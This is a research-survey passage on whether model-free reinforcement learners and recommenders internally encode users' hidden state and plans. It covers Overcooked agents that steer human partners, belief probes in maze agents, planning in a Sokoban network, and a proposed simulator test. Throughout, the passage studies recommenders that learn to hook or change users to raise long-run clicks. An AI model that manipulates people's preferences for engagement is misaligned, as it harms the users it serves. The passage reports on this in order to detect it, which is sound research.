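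The closest comparison between supplied and unsupplied estimates comes from a cooking game with real people. In *Learning to Influence Human Behavior with Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Levine and Dragan (2023) trained agents on recordings of people playing a simplified version of *Overcooked*, in which two players prepare and deliver soups together. The agents then played with ten people. Dragan had also worked on the preference-shift experiment.

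In one task, a soup earned double if the human partner delivered it. An agent with no memory and no model of its partner learned to leave a plate on the counter near the partner, who then picked it up and served the soup. No recording contained this whole sequence. Some showed a player putting a plate down by mistake, and others could show a player picking up a plate that happened to be close. Model-free value updates can combine such pieces, as they did in the video example when they gave commentary credit for later clicks.

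Another task doubled the reward for soups made only of tomatoes, and agents could influence their partners by blocking the way to the onions. Hong and colleagues compared an agent that was given a history of recent play with one that also had a separate network for describing the partner's current strategy. They trained that network to produce descriptions that helped predict what would happen next. Both agents did much better than one that received only the present situation. The agent with the separate network did noticeably better than the one with only the history, although both had the same information.

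The argument about optimal policies implies that the two agents had the same best achievable score, so the difference in their performance must have come from the policies that training found. Hong and colleagues suggest that networks train more effectively when they learn about people's behaviour separately from how to influence it. All the agents performed about equally with a scripted partner that always fetched onions, which indicates that the better ones had gained their advantage by changing what people did.

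The result suggests that the estimates Carroll and colleagues supplied could have affected what their network learned, though it comes from a cooking game rather than a recommender. Hong and colleagues compared the agents' rewards and behaviour, not their activations, so it is unclear what the agent with only a history had encoded. That agent might have estimated its partner's strategy, or followed a rule such as blocking the onions whenever the partner had recently walked towards them. Even the agent with the separate network received only a description of the partner's current strategy, with no prediction of how blocking would change it.

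Researchers could run the missing comparison on simulated users. In *SARDINE*, Deffayet, Thonet and colleagues (2023) built a simulator in which the items people click change their preferences and repeated content can bore them. Some versions reveal the user state to the recommender, while others partly hide it. Deffayet and colleagues argue that a recommender doesn't need perfect knowledge of the user model to increase engagement effectively. If so, a high score in the versions that partly hide the state would not be enough to show that a recommender had reconstructed it.

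## Recurrent Q-learners in mazes: estimates of hidden state that training did not ask for

Researchers have tested whether recurrent networks learn to reconstruct a hidden state, though mostly in mazes and games rather than with simulated users. Unlike Carroll and colleagues' recommender, these networks were not given ready-made estimates of that state. Many still came to carry information about it, even though they were trained only to predict or collect reward.

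### Updating a belief after each recommendation

Suppose the recommender can no longer see whether the two-state user is neutral or hooked. It knows only that the user starts out neutral, and it sees clicks. The first showing of B hooks the user half the time, so the chance that the user is hooked before the second showing is 0.5. A hooked user clicks B 90% of the time and a neutral one 20% of the time. If the user clicks on the second showing, Bayes' rule gives

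$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.9}{0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.2} = 0.82$$

If the user doesn't click, the chance falls to 0.05/0.45 = 0.11. But the second showing may have hooked a user who was still neutral, so before the third showing the chance is 0.82 + 0.5 × 0.18 = 0.91 after a click and 0.11 + 0.5 × 0.89 = 0.56 after no click. Showing A would not change the belief, because A doesn't change users and both kinds of user click it equally often.

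The same calculation works for any number of states. Let $b(s)$ be the current probability of state $s$, $T(s' \mid s,a)$ the chance that action $a$ turns $s$ into $s'$, and $O(o' \mid s')$ the chance of observing $o'$ in the new state. The updated belief is

$$b'(s') = \frac{O(o' \mid s')\,\sum_s T(s' \mid s,a)\,b(s)}{\sum_{s''} O(o' \mid s'')\,\sum_s T(s'' \mid s,a)\,b(s)}$$

The sum over $s$ predicts the effect of the last action, the factor $O$ corrects that prediction using the new observation, and the denominator makes the probabilities add up to 1. For a recommender, $O$ also depends on which item the user is now looking at.

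A far-sighted recommender shows B whatever it believes about the user's state, but the value of showing B depends on that belief. The value is 7.73 if the user is certainly neutral and 9.00 if the user is certainly hooked, and it rises linearly with the probability that the user is hooked. Before the third showing, it is 8.88 if the user clicked at the second showing and 8.43 if not. Q-learning trains a network to estimate these values, so a network that represented the belief would make smaller errors than one that gave every user the same average value.

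In other problems the best choice depends on the belief too. Two histories that lead to the same belief have the same optimal action values, so a learner loses nothing by replacing the history with the belief. A recurrent network is also suited to computing the belief, because it updates its activations using their previous values, the last action and the latest observation, and the belief can be updated in the same way. However, Q-learning does not require the network to compute it.

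### Measuring the belief inside a Q-learner

Lambrechts, Bolland and Ernst (2022), in *Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments*, tested whether recurrent Q-networks learn to estimate hidden state without being trained to do so. The networks received only their own actions and observations. Each network used one of five kinds of memory cell, which differ in how they combine stored numbers with new input: the long short-term memory (LSTM), the gated recurrent unit (GRU), a simplified GRU, and two bistable cells designed to hold information for a long time.

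In the first task, the T-Maze, an agent walks down a corridor to a junction where a treasure lies up or down. A signal at the start shows which, and after that every square of the corridor looks the same. Reaching the treasure gives a reward of 4, while bumping into a wall or taking the wrong turn carries a penalty of 0.1. In the second task, Mountain Hike, the agent crosses mountains and observes only a noisy reading of its altitude. Its actual altitude determines its reward. A harder version also hides the direction the agent is facing. Lambrechts and colleagues wrote the rules of both tasks, so they could calculate the correct belief in the maze and approximate it on the mountain.

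They then estimated the mutual information between the belief and the network's activations, which is the amount by which knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. One bit halves a set of equally likely possibilities. A maze with a 50-step corridor has 102 combinations of position and treasure location before the agent makes its final turn. An agent on the best route visits them equally often, so full knowledge of the belief amounts to $\log_2 102 = 6.67$ bits.

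Mutual information and reward both rose during training, with a correlation of 0.82 in the 50-step maze. No network with less than 5 bits of mutual information reached the maximum reward, and the best networks had about 6.5 bits, close to the upper limit. Five bits would narrow the 102 possibilities to about three.

The best route requires much less memory than this. An agent can walk right until it sees the junction and then turn towards the treasure, so it only has to remember the first signal, which is one bit. Accurate estimates of action values also require the agent's position, because with the discount factor of 0.98, the treasure is worth 1.46 at the start of the corridor and 4 at the junction. Lambrechts and colleagues note that estimating action values generally requires more information about the history than following the best policy. Encoding how far a user has changed could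 likewise help a Q-learning recommender estimate action values, even when this would not alter its next recommendation.

The correlation of 0.82 was the highest of the five tasks. It was between 0.53 and 0.60 in the other four: a 100-step maze, a maze where the agent sometimes moved in a random direction, and the two mountain tasks. Reward and information both tend to rise during training, which alone would produce some correlation. Accurate beliefs also may not lead to good decisions. *Particle Belief Representations for Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (2026) compared ways of encoding a belief as input for a learner on eight tasks, and found that an encoding can preserve the belief accurately and still be a poor basis for choosing actions.

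Mutual information also counts information in any form, however scrambled, whereas Li and colleagues' definition of a world model requires that a simple function be able to read it. In the plain maze, a network could score well by counting its steps, because on the best route the number of steps determines the position. Lambrechts and colleagues partly addressed this by testing GRU networks on histories that included random actions. Mutual information still rose during training, even when every action was random, but it was lower with more randomness.

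### Information that does not affect reward

Lambrechts and colleagues tested whether the network encoded the belief simply because it retained everything it observed. They added one or four hidden variables that drifted at random and had no effect on reward. The network received noisy observations of these variables, so it could have tracked them too. In the GRU networks, information about the relevant variables increased during training while information about the irrelevant ones decreased. Both trends continued long after the agent had found the best policy for the maze.

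The selection was not perfect. With four irrelevant variables in the maze, the GRU networks still carried more bits about them than about the relevant ones, because the irrelevant ones contained much more information. One of the bistable cells did not discard irrelevant information in the maze at all, and with four irrelevant variables it also failed to gain relevant information or earn a high reward.

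These results suggest a prediction about recommenders. Suppose half of all new users are susceptible, so B hooks them as before, while the other half are immune and always click B 20% of the time. The two groups behave identically until a showing of B hooks someone. The chance that a user is susceptible rises from 0.5 to 0.73 if they click on the second showing, and falls to 0.36 if they don't.

With a discount factor of 0.9, always showing A to these users is worth 5.0 and always showing B is worth 4.86. A recommender could get 5.21 by showing B twice, then continuing with B if the user clicked the second time and switching to A for good if not. A network trained for long-run clicks can therefore benefit from encoding susceptibility.

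A myopic recommender shows A to new users from the start, and its action values for a neutral user are the same whether or not the user is susceptible. Information about susceptibility should therefore fade during training. Random exploration could preserve a little of it, because a susceptible user who has been shown B is more likely to click B the next time, so susceptibility then helps to predict immediate clicks too.

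The prediction is only about users' susceptibility. Whether a user is already hooked affects the next click, so even a myopic recommender benefits from encoding it. A far-sighted recommender can encode only what its data reveal. If it had shown a user only A, their clicks would contain no information about whether B could hook them.

### User dynamics inside the update rule

A correct belief update depends on how items change users. A network that starts out certain that a user is neutral must raise its estimate of the chance that the user is hooked from 0 to 0.5 after one showing of B, and later from 0.82 to 0.91 to account for the second showing. Both steps use the probability that B hooks a neutral user. If B never hooked anybody, the correct belief would stay at 0 whatever the user clicked. A network that tracks the belief correctly over many different histories therefore has weights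 that reproduce each item's effect on users, even though nobody trained it to predict those effects.

An outsider could recover the hooking probability by giving the network an input in which B is shown once and reading the belief from its activations. But in the table for the two-state user, that probability was present only in how the entries related to each other, and relearning one row destroyed it.

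To look ahead, the network would have to run the update for both A and B before showing either, then compare the results. An outsider could imitate this by feeding the network invented histories, but the network itself only has to convert its current activations into action values.

The network could therefore still fail the revaluation test. Suppose it calculates the value of B as 7.73 times the chance that the user is neutral plus 9.00 times the chance that the user is hooked. If hooked users grew tired of B, new experience with users who were certainly hooked would lower the 9.00 but leave the 7.73 unchanged, so the network would keep showing B to new users.

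High mutual information in a maze also doesn't show that a network has learned the exact update. It might use a cruder rule that works on histories like those in training, such as one that combines the number of times it has shown B with the number of recent clicks.

### Belief-like activity without training

Hennig, Romero Pinto and colleagues (2023), in *Emergence of belief-like representations through reinforcement learning*, found that even an untrained network can contain much of the belief. They trained recurrent networks to predict reward in tasks modelled on experiments with mice. The networks learned only to estimate value and did not choose actions. In one task, an odour is usually followed by a drink within about three seconds, but 10% of the time no drink comes. An animal that has waited for a while must judge whether the drink is late or not coming.

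After training, a linear function of the activity of 50 units explained 67% of the variation in the correct beliefs. Before training, it already explained 41%. A recurrent network with random weights responds differently to different histories, so its activity preserves much of what has happened, and a probe can learn to estimate the belief from it. Hennig and colleagues also found that a network with well-chosen random weights could estimate value almost as well as a fully trained one when they trained only the final step, which turns activity into a value.

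However, trained networks with only two units estimated value accurately, even though their activity resembled the beliefs much less. A network can therefore estimate value well without a belief that a linear probe can decode.

Trained and untrained networks differed more reliably in how their activity changed over time. In this task, the correct belief takes longer to settle after an odour than after a drink, because the longest possible wait for a drink exceeds the minimum gap between trials. Activity also took longer to settle after an odour in every trained network with 50 units, but not in the untrained ones. Researchers could test a recommender in the same way by comparing how long its activations keep changing after events that should affect beliefs for different lengths of time. If they used a probe instead, they would also need to run it on an untrained copy of the recommender.

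Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020) had met the same problem in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*. Some of their agents played a game with two slot machines whose payout rates changed from one episode to the next. The best possible player needs to remember only the wins and losses on each machine. Agents trained with a policy-gradient method earned almost exactly as much as that player, and the researchers could translate the agents' activations into the best player's memory. But untrained networks often matched that memory about as closely, probably because they kept a record of every input. The payout rates also stayed fixed within an episode, so an agent could learn the hidden state without learning how anything changes it.

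### Maps and partners

Wijmans, Savva and colleagues (2023), in *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents*, did find a clear difference between trained and untrained networks. Their agents had to reach a goal in a simulated house using only information about their own movement and the goal's location. They succeeded 95% of the time in houses they had never visited. A separate network could reconstruct part of the floor plan from an agent's memory. The reconstructed and true maps overlapped by 32.5% on average, compared with 12.5% when an untrained network had followed the same path.

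Wijmans and colleagues also copied an agent's final memory into a second agent, which they had trained to use such memories, and sent it from the same start to the same goal. The second agent took shortcuts and avoided the first agent's detours. Its paths were about 85% as efficient as the shortest route, compared with 63% for the first agent. The memory held less information about detours than about the rest of the journey, which fits the finding that training discards information that doesn't help to earn reward.

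Wijmans and colleagues found no convincing evidence of such maps in agents that also had a depth camera, and suggest that the camera made simpler strategies possible. A recommender that receives detailed summaries of a user, such as the six counts in the user tampering experiment, may similarly be less likely to form its own estimate. The houses stayed the same while the agents moved through them, so these maps represent a state but not how actions change it.

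People are a different kind of hidden state, because they respond to what a system does. *Do deep reinforcement learning agents model intentions?* (2018) reported that simple probes could decode other agents' goals from a learner's hidden layers in a task that required coordination. In *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)*, Mon-Williams, Taylor-Davies and colleagues (2025) varied whether the learner could influence its partner. They used PPO to train recurrent agents to play *Overcooked* with other networks, which worked at different speeds when preparing ingredients and when serving soup. The learner could not observe these speeds directly, but it could decide which job its partner did.

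At the start of a game, probes could not read the partner's speeds from the learner's memory, but they became more accurate as the game went on. They were much less accurate for agents that had trained with the same range of partners but could not assign jobs. Those agents encoded less about their partners' speeds than agents that had trained with only one partner.

The result agrees with the prediction for recommenders, since the learner encoded a hidden trait of its partner more fully when it could use the trait to direct what the partner did. However, the learner chose the partner's job and could not change the trait itself, which was how fast the partner worked. The experiment is therefore evidence about whether a learner encodes another agent's state, but not about whether it encodes how that state changes. Mon-Williams and colleagues tested only one game, with artificial partners.

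### Networks trained to predict

Training a network to predict what comes next favors tracking more of the belief than training it on reward does, because information about anything that affects future observations can improve its predictions. *Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream* (2024) found that a linear function could recover detailed beliefs from the activations of small transformers, the type of network used in language models. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) found the same in pretrained language models given long sequences generated by hidden Markov models.

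Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026), in *Beliefs in feedback*, trained transformers on sequences from two simple simulated agents. Each agent's output was the other's input, much as recommendations affect a user, whose clicks affect later recommendations. The transformers represented beliefs about the two agents separately. When the researchers replaced a transformer's belief about one agent with a belief from another sequence, its predictions moved about 98% of the way to those Bayes' rule requires. The method did not work for every pair of agents they tried.

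Lambrechts and colleagues did not alter activations in this way, so their experiments do not show whether the Q-networks' choices depended on the information about the belief. Either experiment would be harder to repeat on a recommender in use, because nobody knows a real user's state or dynamics, so nobody can calculate the correct belief to compare with the network's activations.

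## A Sokoban player: planning found inside a model-free network

The maze experiments showed that recurrent networks carried information about hidden states, but did not test whether a network looks ahead before it acts. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) tested this on a network that plays the puzzle game Sokoban. They found that it forms plans internally and acts on them, although nobody gave it a model of the game.

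### The puzzle and the network

In Sokoban, a player moves around an 8 by 8 grid and must push four boxes onto four targets. The player can't pull boxes, so a single push into a corner can make a level impossible to finish. The network receives a reward of 1 for pushing a box onto a target, -1 for pushing it off again, 10 for finishing the level and -0.01 at every step.

The network follows a design that Guez and colleagues introduced in 2019. It has three recurrent layers, each storing 32 numbers for every square, so its memory has the same layout as the board. Before each move, the network runs through all three layers three times. Bush and colleagues trained it for 250 million steps on 900,000 levels, using a policy-gradient method with a learned value estimate. The training did not require it to predict the next board. The trained network solved 97.3% of levels it had not seen.

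Earlier work had found that networks of this kind solve more levels if they have to stand still for a few steps first. They could be using the extra computation to plan, but it might also help a network that follows an elaborate set of rules of thumb. Bush and colleagues therefore counted the network as planning only if it formed sequences of possible future actions, evaluated them by predicting their consequences, and was influenced by them when choosing its moves.

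### Reading the plan square by square

Bush and colleagues first guessed how the network might represent a plan. They chose two concepts, each of which gives every square a label. One is the direction from which the player will next step onto the square, and the other is the direction in which the player will next push a box off it. The labels are up, down, left, right and never. The correct label depends on what the network goes on to do, so the researchers could label the squares only after it had finished each level.

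They then trained linear probes to predict a square's label from the 32 numbers that one layer stores for it. Most squares have the label "never", so a probe that always gave that answer would usually be right. The researchers therefore used macro F1, a score between 0 and 1 that gives all five labels equal weight. For box pushes, the probe scored about 0.93 at the second layer, while the same kind of probe scored 0.25 when given the square's contents on the board instead. When the eight neighbouring squares were included, the layer probe scored 0.95 and the board probe 0.52. The network had therefore computed information that a linear probe could not get from the nearby board.

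Bush and colleagues also used probes to test whether the network stores its plan as a list of moves, such as "left in one step, up in two". Probes for the move a given number of steps ahead did only slightly better than probes that read the board, which counts against this hypothesis.

### Watching plans form

Across the whole board, the decoded labels usually join up into routes from boxes to targets. Bush and colleagues decoded them at successive moments and saw the network extend several routes at once, forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. In some levels it began with a direct route that was blocked, then replaced it with a longer one. It could also reroute when the researchers added a wall mid-game. When they removed a wall to open a shortcut, it kept to the longer route in two of five published examples.

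These examples suggest that the network evaluates its plans, but the researchers hand-picked the examples, so they do not show how often it does. The experiments with extra time are more systematic. When the network had to stand still for five steps, which gave it 15 more rounds of computation, the decoded plans became steadily better predictions of its later actions.

Bush and colleagues also built levels in which the obvious first push blocks a corridor with another box at its far end. To solve at least half of these levels, the network needed no extra time when the corridor was two squares long, but three extra steps when it was fourteen squares long. A longer corridor would slow a search that works back from the far end, but there is no obvious reason it would slow a rule that recognised blocked corridors without searching.

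The researchers also examined copies of the network saved every million steps during the first 50 million steps of training. Copies with higher probe scores tended to solve more additional levels when given extra time. Both quantities rise during training, so the correlation alone is weak evidence that one depends on the other.

### Changing the plan

To find out whether the network acts on these plans, Bush and colleagues changed them. A linear probe has a list of 32 weights $w_k$ for each label $k$. Adding these weights to the numbers $g$ stored for a square pushes the network towards representing that label:

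$$g' = g + w_k$$

The researchers used 200 levels in which the player could reach the boxes by a short or a long path, and 200 in which the player could push a box along a short or a long route. Without intervention, the network took the short option. The researchers added the "never" label to the short option and a direction label to the start of the long one. They counted an intervention as successful only if the network then solved the level using the long option. For comparison, they repeated the procedure with random weights of similar size.

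| Success rate | Player's path: probe weights | Player's path: random weights | Box's route: probe weights | Box's route: random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| Layer 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| Layer 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random weights succeeded surprisingly often with the player's path. Their results varied widely, with a standard deviation of 38 percentage points at layer 3, so some random changes must have worked much of the time. Perhaps almost any disturbance along the short path can stop the network from taking it. The box results at layer 3 are clearer because random weights rarely worked there.

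Another test more directly examines whether the network looks ahead. In 200 corridor levels, the network always made the blocking push and failed. Bush and colleagues changed its plan to represent the player walking into the corridor later on. This information about a later step changed the network's immediate move. The network first pushed the box out of the way, and could then solve levels that it otherwise failed.

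### What a probe cannot show

A successful probe may have computed the answer itself, which is why Bush and colleagues kept their probes small and compared them with probes that read the board. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed also training the same probe on a control task, in which each input has a fixed but random label, so the probe can succeed only by memorising. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. This check isn't foolproof. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a probe that had appeared selective on other tests scored 74% on random labels for words. If activations identify a word, a probe can use them to look up whatever label that word was given.

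A probe may also detect something that is only correlated with the property of interest. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) guards against probes that detect only how far along a language model is in its reasoning. One control gives every state at the same position the same random label, and another shuffles the true labels among states at the same position. Probes of recommenders need similar controls, because a user who has seen more recommendations has usually changed more.

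A property that the network encodes may still have little effect on its behavior. In *Decision-Metric Alignment in Latent World Models* (2026), four models had almost identical probe scores for the state of a control task, yet their success rates ranged from 49% to 93%. Interventions directly test whether a network uses a property, but they need controls too. *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models* (2026) requires that a change leave unrelated information intact and have a different effect from random changes and changes aimed at the wrong target.

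An intervention can fail because the probe found the wrong direction in the network's activations. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, trained a network of the same design and tested it on standard hard levels. Their probe predicted the player's direction well, with a score of 0.72, but using it to change activations redirected the player in at most 21% of cases. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, located the activations that carry the player's path and succeeded in 53% of cases by changing them directly. They explain that the earlier probes had also put weight on activations that only correlated with the plan, and that the player's path matters only when the player isn't pushing a box.

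Researchers disagree about how much a failed probe proves. *Excess Separability* (2026) calls it weak evidence that a property is absent, because the network may represent the property in a form that a linear probe cannot read, or in another part of the network. *Representation in large language models* (2025) argues that if every attempted probe fails, this is strong but not conclusive evidence that the network relies on something like a lookup table. The second view is more convincing when the same probes succeed on a similar network known to contain the information.

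### Whether the network searches

In their 2024 analysis, Taufeeque and colleagues confirmed that the network has a plan and uses it. Their probe predicted over 90% of box movements 50 steps ahead. They also found that the network sometimes walks in circles early in a level, and that its plan improves faster while it does so. They found no sign that the network generates several complete plans, estimates the value of each and picks the best, though they held this conclusion with low confidence. This finding is relevant to Bush and colleagues' second condition, that a planner must evaluate its plans.

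The 2025 analysis explains how the network can choose between routes without scoring them in that way. Some of the numbers it stores for each square represent a direction a box will move from there. The network's weights extend a route by spreading activity to the next square in that direction. Walls produce negative activity that travels back along a route and erases it. When two routes compete for the same box, the stronger one suppresses the other. Shorter routes usually win because they connect to the target first, without the network calculating that they are shorter.

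Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that the weights contain part of a transition model, because they encode where each push moves a box. When the researchers erased the network's memory in the 59 sets of numbers that carry routes, its success rate fell by 58%, compared with 11% when they erased the other 37 sets. Main parts of the mechanism also appeared in four networks trained separately. This is strong evidence that the model-free network encodes the dynamics of its world and uses them to choose moves, even if its procedure differs from a textbook search.

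Value estimates alone support a weaker conclusion. In *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function*, Naderi, Akherati and Chen (2026) trained a model-free network on Crafter, a simplified version of *Minecraft*, and changed single facts in its input. A player needs an iron pickaxe to collect a diamond. In 96% of the situations tested, the network assigned its highest value to inputs with both a diamond and an iron pickaxe, rather than just one or neither. Naderi and colleagues interpret this as an implicit world model, but cached values would show the same pattern, because reward follows only when both are present.

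### What the puzzle has that recommendation lacks

A recommender has less information than a Sokoban player, who sees the whole board, including the goals. It sees only clicks, and its click history doesn't show what a click will be worth. The effects of its actions are also less certain, because the same video may change one person and not another, while a given move in Sokoban always has the same result.

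Looking ahead also helps far more in Sokoban than in recommendation. The 900,000 training levels all need different solutions, and a single bad push can make any of them unsolvable, so memorised sequences are of little use. In the two-state example, "show B to everyone" is the best policy for every user. Even where users differ, a recommender serves similar users repeatedly and can store what worked.

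Learning can be harder simply because the state is hidden. In *When Does Reward Teach State?*, Allchin (2026) trained recurrent networks to steer small machines whose state was hidden from them. Networks of the same design tracked the state almost perfectly when trained on the correct answers. When they learned from reward alone, probes recovered less than half of what they could have about the state in 106 of 153 randomly generated machines. Most of those networks also earned poor rewards, but two earned at least 85% of the best possible reward without encoding the state well. Allchin's networks received a reward only at the end of each episode, so a recommender trained on clicks after every recommendation might learn a user's state more easily.

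The network's layout also helped Bush and colleagues, because they could look for each part of the plan at the matching square of the board. A recommender has no board, so researchers would have to search a whole layer and decide for themselves what a plan to change a user might consist of. Bush and colleagues found signs of planning in a second type of network and in a simplified *Pac-Man*, but they leave open whether model-free networks generally learn to plan.

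### A matching experiment for a recommender

Researchers could apply the same method to a recommender in a simulator, where they know each user's true state. AI agents could do some of this work. In *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, Du and Chung (2026) gave teams of agents a trained Sokoban network but withheld Bush and colleagues' findings. On average the agents rediscovered 8.3 of 11 findings, though they did worse on interventions than on probes.

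Suppose users of a simulated video site click cooking videos 50% of the time. They click chess and opera videos 20% of the time, except that fans of either click their favourite kind 90% of the time. A chess trailer turns a new user into a chess fan half the time, and an opera trailer turns one into an opera fan 40% of the time. People click trailers only 10% of the time, and nobody acquires a second taste or loses the first. Some users are already fans when they arrive, and their click history shows it.

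With a discount factor of 0.9, showing a new user only cooking videos is worth 5.0 clicks. Three opera trailers followed by opera videos are worth 5.7, and three chess trailers followed by chess videos are worth 6.2. A far-sighted recommender should therefore start new users on chess trailers. It can do even better by using later clicks to judge whether the trailers have worked.

The recommender would be a recurrent network trained without a model. Its last hidden state would serve as its summary of the user, as in the system in *Recency Dropout for Recurrent Recommender Systems* (2022). The network would receive the items shown and the raw clicks, but no ready-made estimates of taste. Researchers should also train a copy of the network on the users' true tastes, as Allchin did with the machines' states, to confirm that the network is large enough to track them.

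One probe would predict from the network's activations whether the user is currently a chess fan. It should beat equally simple probes trained on the raw history and on an untrained copy of the network, and it should pass the controls for position in the session.

**Probes for the future.** A second probe would read how likely the user is to be a chess fan after one more trailer, before the recommender has chosen what to show. If $b$ is the chance that the user is a fan already and $h$ is the chance that a trailer converts a new user, the answer is

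$$b + h(1-b)$$

If $h$ is always 0.5, this equals $0.5 + 0.5b$, so any linear probe that can decode the present can also decode the future, even if the network encodes nothing about trailers. The strength of the trailers should therefore vary between sessions, and the recommender should receive a label giving that strength. The probe then has to outperform one that receives $b$, $h$ and the network's scores for each item. The scores are included because even a cached score for the trailer would rise with $h$. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) describes conditional probing, a general way to include such control variables.

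**Interventions.** The researchers would first change the recommender's representation of a new user to that of a chess fan. If the recommender uses this information, it should switch from chess trailers to chess videos. They would then leave the user's current taste unchanged in the representation and set the predicted effect of chess trailers to zero, which should make the recommender switch to opera trailers. Random changes of the same size should cause neither switch.

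For a revaluation test, the recommender would also have an input for a notice that clicks on chess videos no longer count. During training, the notice would appear only with users who are already chess fans, so the recommender would learn to show them cooking videos instead. The researchers would then display the notice with new users. A recommender that relies on cached values should keep showing chess trailers, while one that predicts the trailers' effect on users should switch to opera trailers. One that has only learned to show cooking videos whenever the notice appears would do so here too. A successor representation could also pass this test, so a second notice should announce that chess fans soon leave the site.

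The notice also helps to interpret the interventions, because what looks like a prediction about the trailer might be only the trailer's cached value. While the notice is in force, turning someone into a chess fan is a mistake because it stops them from becoming an opera fan. Raising the predicted effect of chess trailers should then make the recommender show those trailers less often, whereas raising their cached value would still make it show them more often.

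**A control without influence.** The researchers would also train a control network in a world where trailers don't change users. The definition of user tampering relies on the same comparison. The control network should still encode present tastes, because some users arrive as fans. The researchers would run the same session records through both networks, with labels from the world where trailers work. If the probe for the future does as well on the control network, its success on the first network is not evidence of what that network learned about influence.

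| Test | Cached values only | Cached values and user state | Use of the dynamics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe for present taste | No better than the baselines | Better | Better |
| Probe for a trailer's effect | No better | No better | Better, and better than on the control network |
| Changing the present taste | Same effect as random changes | Recommendation follows the new taste | Recommendation follows the new taste |
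| Changing a trailer's predicted effect | Same effect as random changes | Same effect as random changes | Recommendation changes, and the direction reverses under the notice |
| Notice that chess clicks don't count | Keeps showing chess trailers | Keeps showing chess trailers | Switches to opera trailers |

The results might be mixed. If the probe for a trailer's effect succeeded but changing that prediction made no difference to the recommendations, the network would encode the dynamics without using them. Results could also differ between training runs. In one of Allchin's tasks, changing the encoded state altered the chosen action as predicted in up to 47% of cases in some runs, but in two of five runs it worked no better than a random change.

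A recommender trained on a single fixed catalogue could probably rely on cached values, because showing three chess trailers and then chess videos is a good way to start with every new user. Researchers could then train others on more and more catalogues, with different tastes, trailers and payoffs, until memorised sequences stopped working. If signs of prediction appeared only in the recommenders trained on the most variety, that would suggest that the Sokoban network learned to plan because its levels varied, and not just because of its size or design.

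## Recommenders in use: what their user representations have been shown to hold

Most of what the public knows about recommenders in use comes from companies' descriptions of their own systems. These descriptions cover what each system receives and what it learns to predict, and they indicate that some of the largest systems count only the response to a single video. Bush and colleagues changed the activations of their Sokoban network, but outsiders can rarely do this with a company's recommender, so researchers have examined smaller recommenders that they trained on public data.

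### YouTube's recommenders of 2018 and 2019

*Top-K Off-Policy Correction for a REINFORCE Recommender System* (Chen, Beutel and colleagues, 2018) describes a recurrent network that YouTube used to pick candidate videos from a catalogue of millions. A separate model then ranked the candidates. The network condensed each person's history into a list of numbers. Chen and colleagues trained it with REINFORCE, the policy-gradient method from the hidden-incentive tests, using the person's activity over the next 4 to 10 hours as the reward.

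The function $f$ in the recurrent update, $s_{t+1} = f(s_t, a_t)$, is not trained to predict what the user will do, although the update is written as a state transition and so looks like a model of user dynamics. But $f$ revises the summary after each event, as the networks in the maze experiments did, so it might still contain some user dynamics without being trained to.

Videos that a person saw listed but did not click earn no reward, and training leaves them out. Chen and colleagues also omit them from the user's history because they assume people hardly notice them. The strategy in the cooking example would be hard to learn this way, because it depends on commentary that the user skips at first. The network could still give credit to commentary that somebody happened to click.

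The training data came from older recommenders. Apart from a factor that allows for showing several videos at once, each recorded click changes the policy $\pi$ in proportion to

$$\frac{\pi(a_t \mid s_t)}{\beta(a_t \mid s_t)}\; R_t\; \nabla \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t)$$

$R_t$ is the reward that followed, and $\beta$ is the estimated probability that the older recommenders would have chosen the same video. Dividing by $\beta$ keeps the new policy from copying whatever the older recommenders showed most often. A full correction would include a similar ratio for every later recommendation, but Chen and colleagues drop these later ratios because they make the estimates too noisy. $R_t$ therefore measures what happened when the older recommenders chose the later videos.

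A recommender can learn to change users even from such data. Suppose the records for the two-state user come from a myopic recommender, which shows A to neutral users and B to hooked ones, apart from an occasional random choice. Showing B once to a neutral user and then leaving the myopic recommender in charge is worth

$$0.2 + 0.9\,(0.5 \times 9 + 0.5 \times 5) = 6.5$$

Showing A is worth 5.0. The new policy learns to show B, which is worth more because the older, myopic recommender catered to the users who became hooked. If that recommender had shown A to everyone, B would have been worth only 4.7, and the new policy would have avoided it.

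A year later, Ie, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *SLATEQ*, tested a value-based method on the model that ranks YouTube's candidates. Their network takes features of the user and of each item $i$, and it has two outputs. One estimates the long-term engagement $Q(s,i)$ that follows if the user clicks the item, and the other predicts the click. The value of showing a set of items $A$ combines them:

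$$Q(s,A) = \sum_{i \in A} P(i \mid s,A)\; Q(s,i)$$

The derivation assumes that people change only through what they click. The user dynamics then split in the same way:

$$P(s' \mid s,A) = \sum_{i \in A} P(i \mid s,A)\; P(s' \mid s,i)$$

The first factor is the chance that the user picks item $i$, and the second is how consuming it changes them. The network has an explicit predictor for the choice but not for the change, which affects only the long-term values. Nobody has reported whether the network's layers also learned to encode the change.

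### Short-video recommenders in 2025

*OneRec Technical Report* (2025) describes a system that handled about a quarter of requests on the Chinese video platform Kuaishou. It receives the user's age and gender, the 20 most recent videos, 256 videos the user engaged with strongly, and a compressed history of up to 100,000 more. A transformer turns these inputs into a summary, and a second part of the network generates a code for the video to recommend.

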